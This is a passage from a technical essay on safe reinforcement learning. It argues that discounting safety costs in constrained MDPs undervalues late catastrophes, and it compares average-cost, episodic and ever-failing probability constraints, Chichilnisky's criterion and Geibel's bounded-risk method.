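Arrow himself mentions a safety limit set without discounting. Rules on nuclear waste require a very small probability of a rupture within 10,000 years. He observes that even a modest discount rate would give practically no weight to deaths after the first few hundred years, but he does not say that the rules are wrong.

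The discount rates also differ greatly. Over 1,000 seconds, Arrow's 1% a year reduces the weight of a harm by about three parts in ten million, while a discount factor of 0.99 per second removes nearly all of it. None of these authors defends a rate of 1% a second, and partiality between generations gives little reason to care less about people who will be standing next to the vessel in a quarter of an hour.

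### Unreliable predictions

A more practical argument is that predictions become less accurate further into the future. A predicted harm deserves concern in proportion to the chance that it will happen, so a harm predicted for step 1,000 deserves less concern than one predicted for step 10.

Parfit agrees that predictions about the more distant future are often less likely to be correct, and that we should discount predictions that are more likely to be false, but he denies that this is a reason to discount for time. A harm that happens is just as important if it was hard to predict, and the reliability of predictions does not fall by a fixed percentage every year. Some predictions become more reliable with distance. For example, the steady-risk machine has a 9.5% chance of having broken by step 1,000 and a 99.995% chance by step 100,000.

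A CMDP can already represent doubts of this kind, because the expected cost is an average over the model's transition probabilities. If a designer thinks there is a 40% chance that the vessel will hold, the model should give the explosion a probability of 0.6, and its undiscounted cost is 0.6. Multiplying by $0.99^{1000}$ counts the same doubt a second time and reduces the cost to 0.000026.

A defender might reply that designers rarely know how wrong their models are, and that a discount is a rough substitute for the error estimate they lack. But a wrong model can miss a real catastrophe as easily as it can predict a false one. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plant changes in a way the model does not cover, and that a changed plant bursts its vessel by step 1,000 in 10% of cases. The late-catastrophe policy then has a probability of about $0.37 + 0.63 \times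 0.1 = 0.43$ of causing an explosion by that step, and a policy that is risk-free according to the model has a probability of 0.063. A discount factor of 0.999 gives the two policies scores of 0.37 and 0, because it accounts for the chance that a predicted explosion will not happen but not for explosions the model fails to predict.

Unreliable prediction is a reason for more caution about the distant future at least as often as it is a reason for less. In Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation for proofs of safety, for example, the guarantee weakens with every step, which supports more caution.

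### Someone may still prevent it

Another argument in Parfit's radiation example is that later harms may be preventable. We would have no adequate defence if radiation escaped next year, but somebody may well invent a countermeasure or a cure over four centuries, so an escape in 400 years would be less likely to kill anyone. Parfit accepts this as a reason for less concern, if the optimism is justified, because deaths that do not occur do not matter. This is again a claim about probability, so it belongs in the transition model.

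In a CMDP, the answer depends on who is expected to prevent the catastrophe. If it is the agent, the expected cost already includes its later actions, since a policy covers what the agent does at every step. Under the late-catastrophe policy, by definition, the agent does not release the pressure in time. A better policy may be available, but that does not justify assigning this one a lower cost.

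If the rescuer is a human engineer, the model can include her. Suppose she has a 1 in 500 chance at each step of noticing the rising pressure and shutting the plant down safely. The probability of an explosion at step 1,000 is then $0.998^{1000}$, or 0.135. A discount factor of 0.998 in a model without the engineer gives the same number, so the discount can replace her in this one case. Including both the engineer and a discount factor of 0.99 gives 0.0000058, which reduces the harm once for the possible rescue and again through the discount.

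The substitution fails for other hazards, because the discount depends on the time since the start of the run, while the chance of a rescue depends on the warning. If a part snaps without any sign of wear, the engineer has no more time to respond at step 5,000 than at step 5. Delay also doesn't help after the point of no return, which Thomas and colleagues used to calculate their penalty. If the relief valve jams permanently at step 100, the remaining 900 steps before the explosion can't be used to prevent it, though they might be enough to evacuate the building.

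### When nobody knows the ending chance

Even a designer who accepts the lifetime argument will rarely know the exact chance of ending at each step, and small errors matter. If $\gamma$ is 0.991 instead of 0.99, the weight on a cost at step 1,000 nearly triples.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied this kind of uncertainty for rewards that may disappear before anyone collects them. If the reward disappears at a known, constant rate, exponential discounting is correct. People's actual choices fit a rate that falls with delay, and Sozou explained this by their uncertainty about the rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) brings the result into reinforcement learning, where the usual fixed $\gamma$ amounts to complete certainty about the rate. If the belief about the rate $\lambda$ follows an exponential distribution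 with mean $k$, the average weight at time $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

The weight follows a hyperbola, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. With a mean rate of 0.01 per step, the weight at step 1,000 is 0.091. If the rate were known to be exactly 0.01, the weight would be 0.000045.

Suppose that a designer gives equal odds to $\gamma = 0.99$ (an average life of 100 steps) and $\gamma = 0.9999$ (10,000 steps). The right weight for a cost at a given step is the average of the weights under the two discount factors. Averaging the discount factors first, which gives 0.99495, leads to a very different weight for distant costs.

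| Step | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.9999 | Equal odds on both | Weight at γ = 0.99495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.37 | 0.18 | 10⁻²² |

By step 1,000 the short lifetime contributes almost nothing, so the average is about half the weight for the long one. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) describes a related result for finite models with several discount factors, in which the factor that falls most slowly eventually determines the optimal policy. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about future interest rates similarly favours the lowest possible rate for the very distant future.

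The late-catastrophe policy's cost is now 45 times the threshold of 0.01, and the policy would still fail if the designer gave the longer lifetime a probability of only 1.2%. A catastrophe that is sure to happen passes only if it comes after about 39,000 steps, or nearly 11 hours, compared with less than 8 minutes at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the designer gives a 2% probability to the run never ending, the weight never falls below 0.02, so a sure catastrophe fails the constraint however late it comes.

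The belief should also change as the run continues. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the update for a gamma distribution, a flexible family of beliefs about a positive rate. If the expected rate is $\alpha_0/\beta_0$ at the start, it falls to $\alpha_0/(\beta_0 + t)$ after a time $t$ without an ending. In the case with two lifetimes, a designer who sees the run reach step 500 should be 99.3% sure that it is long-lived. A catastrophe another 1,000 steps ahead then has a weight of 0.90, twice the weight of one 1,000 steps ahead at the start.

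Uncertainty about the chance of ending is a reason to discount less steeply than a best guess of that chance would suggest. The lifetime argument still requires that the ending be independent of the agent's actions and that nothing after it matter. Shwartz also warns that a weighted sum of several discounted costs generally models a process with partial information, not one with several time scales.

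### Pitis's axioms

Another defence would be to prove that any agent with consistent preferences must discount at a fixed rate. Pitis (2019) looked for such a proof in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, but found that the paper's seven axioms don't require a fixed rate. The axioms concern an agent's preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. Four are standard in expected utility theory. A fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour. A sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent's plans for the next step to agree with its preferences once it has acted. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that, as $n$ grows, following a policy for $n$ steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching.

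From these axioms Pitis derives a utility $U$ of the form

$$U(s, a, \pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(s', \pi)\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\pi$ is the policy from then on, and $\Gamma$ takes the place of $\gamma$. It may differ between states and actions and may even exceed 1 for a while, as long as there is discounting in the long run. A fixed $\gamma$ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms do not require one.

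Pitis illustrates the gap with a walker on a cliff who can follow a high, middle or low path forever, or jump down from one to the next. The paths have utilities of 50, 0 and 100, respectively. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards chosen to give the best behaviour its correct value, staying on the high path gets a value of −30 and staying on the middle path gets −20. This wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one, and no other fixed discount factor corrects the order. Pitis proves that, for any such preferences and any $\gamma$ below 1, some reward function makes the best policy optimal and gives it the right value, but worse policies may still be ranked in the wrong order.

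That guarantee is of little use for a safety constraint, because the cost has to be right for every policy the agent might choose, not only the safest one.

The axioms may also not suit constrained agents at all. Suppose the limit on safety cost is 0.01 and there are three policies: A has the highest reward and a cost of 0.01, B has a lower reward and a cost of 0, and C has a cost of 0.02. A and B both meet the limit, so the agent prefers A. But an even gamble between A and C has a cost of 0.015, which breaks the limit, while an even gamble between B and C has a cost of 0.01, which meets it, so the agent prefers the gamble with B. This violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing both options with the same third one not reverse a preference. At most, the axioms can apply to the safety cost alone.

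Horizon continuity assumes the point in dispute, that a catastrophe's effect on utility approaches zero as the catastrophe is moved further into the future. Consider a controller that runs safely for $n$ steps and then bursts its vessel. According to the axiom, its utility must approach that of a controller that never bursts the vessel as $n$ grows. Anyone who wants to limit the probability of ever failing will reject this, because that probability is 1 for every $n$ and 0 only for the controller that stays safe. Pitis describes the axiom as a mild version of impatience, and it is mild in the sense that it constrains only the limit. Since $\Gamma$ may exceed 1 along the way, the axioms don't require a catastrophe at step 1,000 to count for less than one at step 10.

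## Constraints on the long-run average cost

Anyone who rejects horizon continuity needs a way of adding up costs in which a distant explosion keeps its weight. An average-cost constraint drops the discount and divides by time instead. It requires

$$\bar J_C(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_{N-1}\,\bigr] \le d.$$

The long-run average cost gives every step equal weight, and that weight goes to zero as the number of steps grows. Changing the costs of even a million steps therefore does not change the limit.

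This makes the constraint useless when the cost is incurred only once. A catastrophe adds at most 1 to the sum, and $1/N$ shrinks to zero, so all three example policies have an average cost of 0, as would a policy that blew up the plant at step 1. Even a threshold of zero, the only one at which a discounted constraint forbids every catastrophe, rules out none of these policies.

With a persistent cost, the expected cost at step $t$ is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by then, $P(T \le t)$. The long-run average cost therefore approaches $P(T < \infty)$, the probability of ever failing, which a designer can also constrain directly. This average is 0.01 for the early-risk policy and 1 for the other two, so only the early-risk policy satisfies the constraint at $d = 0.01$, as most people would want.

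However, the long-run average cost does not depend on when the catastrophe happens. It is 1 for a vessel that bursts after 16 minutes and for one that bursts after 16 centuries. It is also 1 for a steady-risk machine with a hazard rate of 1 in a trillion per step, which would last about 32,000 years on average at one step per second.

Nobody can run an experiment forever, so in practice researchers average over a finite number of steps. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, even define their "mean valued" constraint that way. The number of steps matters a great deal:

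| Policy (persistent cost) | Average over 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-risk | 0.0099 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Late-catastrophe | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Steady-risk | 0.048 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |

A run of 1,000 steps, numbered 0 to 999, ends one step before the vessel bursts.

### Failures that engineers can repair

The average makes much more sense for failures that happen repeatedly. If engineers immediately replace the broken part of the steady-risk machine each time, the machine breaks about once in 10,000 steps for as long as it runs. With a cost of 1 per failure, its average cost is 0.0001. If they also replace the vessel after every burst and the controller carries on as before, the vessel's average cost is 0.001. The drone's average cost is 0, because after at most a few replacements, a drone will almost certainly survive take-off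 and then fly safely for good.

If each repair of the machine takes an hour (3,600 steps), the machine fails once in 13,600 steps and is out of order 26% of the time. A cost of 1 for each failure averages 0.000074 per step, while a cost of 1 at every step until the repair is finished averages 0.26. The designer therefore has to decide whether to limit failures or downtime. If only failures are limited, slower repairs lower the average cost, because a broken machine can't fail again until it is repaired. The threshold must also be expressed in failures per step. A limit of 0.01 allows one failure every 100 seconds, whereas one failure a day is about 0.000012.

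Losses and delays in a communication network, which Altman's theory was meant for, are harms of this kind. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) give the example of a wireless transmitter that uses as little power as possible while keeping its average delay below a limit. They point out that the designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor or a final step.

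A constraint on the average allows a long safe period to offset later harm. After 10,000 steps without a failure, 100 failures in a row leave the average at 0.0099 failures per step, still below a limit of 0.01. That may be acceptable for lost data packets, but it would be hard to justify for injuries.

### The limit as γ approaches 1

The discounted and average costs are closely related. The weights in a discounted sum add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying the sum by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a weighted average, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the weights even out:

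$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\,J_C(\pi) = \bar J_C(\pi).$$

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, trace this result to work by David Blackwell in 1962. For a persistent cost, the left-hand side is the limit of $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, which is the probability of ever failing. For the late-catastrophe policy, for example, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ reaches 0.99 at $\gamma = 0.99999$. For a one-off cost, the left-hand side is the limit of $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, which is zero.

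Even a large $\gamma$ is not as good as an average, because a discounted constraint with any $\gamma$ below 1 still allows a catastrophe that happens late enough. In Blackwell's theory, the best policy for discounted reward is also best for average reward when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the problem.

Yu and colleagues note that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the corresponding limit on average cost. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, also objects to using discounted cost as a stand-in for long-term safety.

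### The assumption of one recurrent set

Most theory for average costs relies on the unichain assumption, which says that under every policy the system eventually settles into a single set of recurrent states and keeps revisiting all of them. The stricter ergodic assumption requires that the system can get from any state to any other under every policy. Under either assumption, the long-run average does not depend on where the system starts. Zhang and Ross say that most decision processes of practical interest satisfy one of the two.

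An irreversible catastrophe doesn't fit either assumption. It violates the ergodic assumption because the system never leaves the failed state. The unichain assumption allows each policy only one recurrent set, but the early-risk policy has two, since 99% of its drones fly safely for good and the other 1% stay wrecked. The failed state is a recurrent set by itself, so in a finite-state model that satisfies the unichain assumption, every policy must eventually reach it with probability 1. With a persistent cost, every policy then has an average cost of 1, so the constraint can't distinguish between policies.

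Yu and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that the process is weakly communicating. This means the states divide into a group in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and a remainder that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy. The assumption allows a policy to have several recurrent sets, but it still excludes irreversible failures that a policy could avoid. The system never leaves the failed state, so that state must belong to the group. No other state can belong to the group, because no other state can be reached from the failed one. The system therefore eventually leaves every other state under every policy, and the catastrophe is again inevitable.

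The definition of average cost can handle an irreversible catastrophe, but the usual guarantees for learning cannot. I find it hard to see how they could, because an agent that learns by trial and error in a single endless run can't learn much from an error that leaves it with no further choices.

### Expected averages and single runs

The constraint as defined limits an average over all possible runs. In the late 1980s, Keith Ross and Ravi Varadarajan studied a stricter version, which requires the average cost of a single run to stay within the limit with probability 1. If every policy has a single recurrent set, the two versions agree, because all runs of a given policy settle to the same average. For example, every run of the machine with immediate repairs averages one failure per 10,000 steps in the long run.

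The two versions differ sharply for irreversible harm. With a persistent cost, each run of the early-risk policy has an average cost of either 0 or 1. The expected average meets a limit of 0.01, but one run in a hundred exceeds it, so the policy fails the stricter version. Under that version, any limit below 1 rules out every policy that has any chance of catastrophe, so the designer cannot use the limit to set how much risk is acceptable.

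Yu and colleagues also measure violations along the actual run. They prove that, with high probability, the total excess over the limit after $N$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt{N}$, so the excess per step shrinks towards zero. A one-off catastrophe barely changes that total, because it adds only 1. Safe steps can also offset unsafe ones in the total. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) removes similar offsetting in tasks with separate episodes. It adds up only the excesses, so a cautious episode can't compensate for a dangerous one, and proves that this total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

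### Algorithms for average costs

CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, comes with a bound on how far one update can push the discounted cost over its limit. Zhang and Ross showed that this bound says nothing about average cost. After multiplication by $1-\gamma$, it contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 999 at 0.999, and infinite in the limit. They derived a replacement for ergodic problems:

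$$\bar J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + (\kappa^* - 1)\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits the size of the update, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's actions alter long-run cost in the worst state. Kemeny's constant is the average number of steps a policy needs to reach a state drawn at random according to how often the policy visits it, and $\kappa^*$ is the largest value of this constant over all policies.

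The bound is finite, but it is weak when failures are rare and repairs are slow. For a machine that breaks once in 10,000 steps and takes an hour to repair on average, Kemeny's constant is about 2,600. With $\delta = 0.01$, the value in Zhang and Ross's experiments, the multiplier on $\epsilon$ is at least 370, even though the average cost in this problem cannot exceed 1.

Their main experiments concern reward. They trained simulated robots to run, using either average reward or discounted reward. When a robot fell during training, it received a penalty of 100 and continued from a random starting position, so falls were repairable and the task never ended. On the hardest task, a humanoid, the average-reward method collected 50.1% more reward than the best discounted version in tests of up to 1,000 steps, and 913% more in tests of up to 10,000. In ten long tests, the humanoid trained with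 discounted reward fell after a median of 452.5 steps, while the one trained with average reward never fell. This is good evidence that the choice of criterion affects late failures, at least when the agent can fall many times while it learns.

The evidence on constraints is more limited. Zhang and Ross adapted CPO to average costs and required three robots to keep their average speed below 2.0. The robots learned to run within the limit. But a robot that breaks a speed limit can slow down and obey it again a moment later. The tests also lasted at most 1,000 steps, and Zhang and Ross compared their method only with one that had no constraint.

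Agnihotri's thesis presents another algorithm, Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO), first published in 2024 with Rahul Jain and Haipeng Luo. Agnihotri calls it the first practical method of its kind, although Zhang and Ross had already described their adaptation of CPO, which they also abbreviated as ACPO. Agnihotri's algorithm maximises average reward while limiting the size of each update. When an update would break the constraint, a recovery step lowers the cost and deliberately gives up some reward.

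ACPO also bounds the worst violation, using a constant calculated from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. This constant is smaller than Kemeny's, which Zhang and Ross use. Agnihotri describes the bound as tighter, but the lemma behind it fails for a simple machine. Suppose that each step lasts one second, careful handling breaks the machine once in 10,000 steps, careless handling breaks it immediately, and repairs take an hour on average. If a careful policy becomes careless on one working step in 10,000, the share of time out of order rises from 26% to 42%. Kemeny's constant allows a change of up to 19 percentage points, which is consistent with this rise, but Agnihotri's allows less than half a point. The proof of the violation bound depends on that lemma, so the remaining evidence for ACPO is experimental.

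Those experiments used the circle and apple-gathering tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic tasks, with five training runs each. In one traffic task, the agent controls the lights on a three-by-three road grid and may keep a light red for at most five seconds at a time. Agnihotri trained CPO and a close variant, PCPO, with $\gamma = 0.999$ and compared average rewards:

| Task | ACPO's gain over CPO | ACPO's gain over PCPO |
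|---|---|---|
| Gathering, simple point robot | 52.5% | 36.1% |
| Gathering, four-legged robot | 41.1% | 61.5% |

ACPO kept close to the cost limit on the gathering tasks but violated it more on the two traffic tasks. Agnihotri also compared it with two unconstrained methods, adding the cost to their reward with a fixed weight chosen by hand. They did badly, but this is a weak baseline for the same reasons as any fixed penalty. All the harms in these tests can recur, and each test lasted 1,000 steps, so if a controller would have burst its vessel just after the test ended, no violation would have been recorded.

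Yu and colleagues' algorithm adds the running total of violations to the state so that the agent can take its record into account. The penalty for a further violation depends on that total and is zero while the agent has enough credit from earlier safe steps. The guarantee requires finitely many states, known rewards and costs, and a policy that meets the limit with a known margin. Computation grows with $N^{5/2}$, where $N$ is the number of steps, so a run ten times as long takes about 316 times as much computation. In ten trials of 32,000 steps on a small artificial problem, violations grew more slowly than the number of steps, whereas under two of the four comparison methods they grew in proportion to it.

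### Chichilnisky's compromise

A discounted cost gives little weight to the distant future, while a long-run average cost depends only on it. A policy that caused harm at each of its first million steps and none afterwards would have an average cost of zero. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky rules out both faults with axioms requiring that neither the present nor the future dictate society's choices.

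A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one option above another, there is some date after which no change to either option could reverse the ranking. Discounting has this property. For example, if costs lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and two policies' weighted averages differ by 0.001, no change to either policy's costs from step 757 onwards can alter which is better. A criterion is a dictatorship of the future if costs before any given date never affect the ranking, as with the long-run average. Chichilnisky examined these two criteria and several others, including Ramsey's, and found that none satisfies both axioms, which rule out the two kinds of dictatorship.

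A weighted sum of a discounted term and a long-run term does. Applied to safety costs, it could take the form

$$S(\pi) = (1-w)\,(1-\gamma)\,J_C(\pi) + w\,\bar J_C(\pi), \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

With a persistent cost and $\gamma = 0.99$, the three policies score as follows:

| Policy | w = 0 (discounted only) | w = 0.001 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 (average only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-risk | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0095 | 0.01 |
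| Late-catastrophe | 0.000043 | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Steady-risk | 0.0098 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 1 |

At $w = 0.5$ and $d = 0.01$, only the early-risk policy passes. If $w$ drops to $0.001$, the late-catastrophe policy passes again. A certain catastrophe scores at least $w$ however late it comes, so the constraint rejects any policy that is certain to fail if $w$ is greater than $d$. More generally, any policy that passes has at most a $d/w$ chance of ever failing. Delay still lowers a catastrophe's score, but by at most a factor of $1/w$. At $w = 0.5$, for example, the constraint allows a 1% chance of immediate catastrophe or nearly a 2% chance of a very distant one.

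The sum has some of the weaknesses of its parts. When a cost occurs only once, the average term is zero and only the discounted term remains. The machine that lasts 32,000 years on average still scores about 0.5 and fails, because it is certain to break down eventually.

Chichilnisky later connected the criterion to constraints, stating in *Avoiding extinction* (2009) that maximising discounted utility subject to long-run survival is equivalent to maximising a utility that treats the present and the future equally. A CMDP with a discounted reward and an average-cost constraint has much the same structure. The designer chooses a limit on long-run harm, and the algorithm finds the Lagrange multiplier, which weights that harm against discounted reward.

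## Constraints without discounting, over an episode or without end

Both parts of Chichilnisky's sum weight a cost by when it comes. A designer can avoid this by adding up the costs as they stand and stopping at a fixed step. The undiscounted episodic constraint requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_H\,\bigr] \le d.$$

The sum includes step $H$, so an episode with $H = 1{,}000$ is just long enough to include the bursting vessel. With a one-off cost, a run's total cost is 1 if the catastrophe happens at or before step $H$ and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is therefore $P(T \le H)$, the probability of catastrophe within $H$ steps, and a threshold of 0.01 directly limits that probability to 1%.

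At $H = 1{,}000$, only the early-risk policy meets a limit of 0.01. However, the scores still depend on timing, through the choice of $H$ and the kind of cost:

| Policy | One-off, H = 900 | One-off, H = 1,000 | One-off, no time limit | Persistent, H = 1,000 | Persistent, H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-risk | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.91 | 99.9 |
| Late-catastrophe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9,001 |
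| Steady-risk | 0.086 | 0.095 | 1 | 48.4 | 3,679 |

### Where the episode ends

At $H = 900$ the late-catastrophe policy has a perfect score, because an episodic constraint gives a catastrophe full weight up to step $H$ and none afterwards. A discount instead reduces the weight gradually. Under the episodic constraint, an agent gains nothing by delaying an explosion from step 300 to step 800, but delaying it from step 800 to step 901 removes its whole weight.

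The score of zero is correct if operators stop the process at step 900 and release the pressure, but wrong if the controller keeps running or the next episode starts with the pressure left over from the last one. $H$ should therefore be based on how long the system will be in use, which may be much longer than a training run.

The threshold also applies to each episode separately. A plant that runs 1,000-second episodes around the clock completes 86 a day. With a 1% risk in each, the chance of at least one catastrophe that day is 58%.

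With a persistent cost, timing matters again even without discounting, because a catastrophe at step $T$ adds $H - T + 1$ to the sum. At $H = 1{,}000$, a 1% chance of catastrophe at step 10 scores $0.01 \times 991 = 9.91$, whereas certain catastrophe at step 1,000 scores 1, so the late-catastrophe policy again looks like the safest of the three. Its score equals that of the early-risk policy at $H = 1{,}009$ and is by far the worst of the three at $H = 10{,}000$.

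An undiscounted limit on such a count also limits the probability of harm, but Mestres and colleagues point out that the two limits are not equivalent. The early-risk policy, for example, has exactly a 1% chance of catastrophe, yet its expected count is 991 times a limit of 0.01.

### Removing the time limit

A designer who doesn't want to choose $H$ can limit $P(T < \infty)$, the probability of ever failing. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as a limit on the chance of ever reaching a bad state. The three policies score the same on this measure as on the long-run average of a persistent cost, but this measure needs only a one-off cost.

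The difficulty is that many useful systems can't meet such a limit. Let $h_t$ be the hazard rate at step $t$. The chance of getting past step $t$ without a catastrophe is

$$P(T > t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t).$$

If the hazard rate never falls below some fixed $h > 0$, this product is at most $(1-h)^t$, which shrinks to zero. The policy is then certain to fail eventually, however small $h$ is, so it violates every limit below 1.

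A hazard rate that falls towards zero may still not be enough. Since $1 - x \le e^{-x}$, the product is at most $e^{-(h_1 + \cdots + h_t)}$, so failure is certain whenever the hazard rates add up to infinity. On the other hand, the probability of ever failing can't exceed their sum, so hazard rates that add up to at most $d$ always satisfy the constraint. The following four start at 1 in 10,000 and fall at different speeds:

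| Hazard rate at step t | Failure by step 1,000 | Failure by step 1,000,000 | Failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (constant) | 9.5% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001/√t | 0.62% | 18% | 100% |
| 0.0001/t | 0.075% | 0.14% | 100% |
| 0.0001 × 0.99^(t−1) | 0.995% | 0.995% | 0.995% |

Only the last meets a limit of 1%. Its hazard rate falls by 1% at every step, so the rates sum to $0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$. A machine behaves almost like this if, at each step, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking and a 1% chance of finishing its work and shutting down for good. The probability that it breaks before it finishes is $0.0001/0.0101$, or 0.99%.

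A system with the hazard rate in the third row takes about $10^{43}$ steps to reach even a 1% chance of failure, which at one step per second is vastly longer than the age of the universe. Yet this system violates the constraint, while the system in the last row satisfies it despite being more dangerous over any practical time horizon.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study systems with a fixed policy and continual random disturbances. They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of remaining in the safe region forever if and only if the region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The proof assumes continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe region, and disturbances that stay within known bounds. For systems with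 a choice of actions, *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) similarly concludes that the safe region must contain an "attractor".

Wu and colleagues use their result to reduce an endless problem to a finite one. Their method first computes an invariant set. It then uses samples of the disturbances to certify, with a chosen level of confidence, that the system will probably reach this set within a fixed number of steps without leaving the safe region. The method doesn't require the probability of each disturbance, but it does require bounds on the disturbances. The bounds are necessary because if each step carried even a tiny fixed chance of a gust strong enough to push the system out of the safe region from anywhere, the hazard rate would again have a positive lower bound and the system would be certain to fail eventually.

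Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) observe in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions. They say this is why limits on the probability of being unsafe at each step are popular for endless tasks. For temporary harms, such limits are much weaker than a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe. If a system has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe at each of 1,000 steps, it is almost certain to be unsafe at least once.

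The step-by-step limit doesn't solve the problem for an irreversible catastrophe, though. The probability of being in the failed state at step $t$ is $P(T \le t)$, so if it stays at or below 1% at every step, the probability of ever failing is also at most 1%. A designer whose system has a steady risk therefore still has to choose a finite period, as the nuclear-waste rules that Arrow mentioned do. For a controller that acts once a second, a limit of 1% over ten years allows a constant hazard rate of about 3 in 100 billion per step.

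### Geibel's bounded risk

The idea of discounting the reward but not the risk is at least 25 years old. In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel (2001) looked for the policy with the most discounted reward among those whose risk of ever entering a fatal state stays below a threshold $\omega$. Geibel and Wysotzki developed this idea in a 2005 paper (the online copy is dated 2011).

Their algorithm learns two estimates for every state and action, one of future reward and one of future risk. It chooses actions to maximise

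$$\xi\,V - \rho,$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, $\rho$ is the risk and $\xi$ is a weight that starts at zero. At that point the agent cares only about risk, so the first policy it learns shows whether the threshold is achievable at all. The algorithm then raises $\xi$ a little at a time, letting the agent learn again after each increase, until the risk from one of the relevant starting states goes above $\omega$. This is the Lagrange multiplier from the opposite direction, since dividing by $\xi$ gives $V - \rho/\xi$. The price of risk starts at infinity and comes down as far as the threshold allows.

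The method is a heuristic. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only policies that always take the same action in the same state, partly because such policies are more predictable, but the best policy may not be of this kind when reward and risk have different discount factors. They could guarantee convergence for a fixed $\xi$ only when the two discount factors were equal.

Their grid world was the only experiment that paired discounted reward with undiscounted risk. With a risk threshold of 13%, the policy that maximised reward was too risky from two of the squares, and the algorithm found a policy that met the threshold. Taking risks gained little, though, as the average value was 0.442 for the safest policy and 0.46 for the most rewarding one.

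The larger experiment used a tank that feeds a distillation column, and it discounted neither reward nor risk. Liquid flows into the tank at a random rate, and the controller sets the outflow at each of 16 steps. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the agent loses reward in proportion to the squared deviation from that figure. The risk is the probability that the tank level ever leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. A run ends at the first violation, because later ones wouldn't add to the risk.

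Geibel and Wysotzki compared two learned controllers with a method based on nonlinear programming that Li, Wendt and two co-authors had published in 2002. The older method fixes the whole schedule of outflows in advance. One of the learned controllers does the same, while the other reacts to the level in the tank. The table gives the total squared deviation, with learned results averaged over ten training runs:

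| Controller | 20% risk allowed | 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear programming, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to tank level | 0.0076 | 0.020 |

The controller that reacts to the level did best under both limits, but it had information that the older method doesn't use. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one was 15% better at the looser limit and 29% worse at the stricter one. In a harder version, where the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, the lowest risk the algorithm achieved was 6.2%, so it could not have met a limit of 1%.

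These results show that an agent can learn under an undiscounted limit on risk, at least over 16 steps. They provide little evidence about distant harm, because even at $\gamma = 0.99$ a violation at the last step would keep 85% of its weight. Geibel and Wysotzki thought that for long or endless tasks it might be more natural to give more weight to errors in the near future.

### Shields with a risk allowance

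More recent work extends the approach to longer episodes. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) also maximises discounted reward under an undiscounted limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It uses a shield, a program that blocks any action that would break the safety requirement.

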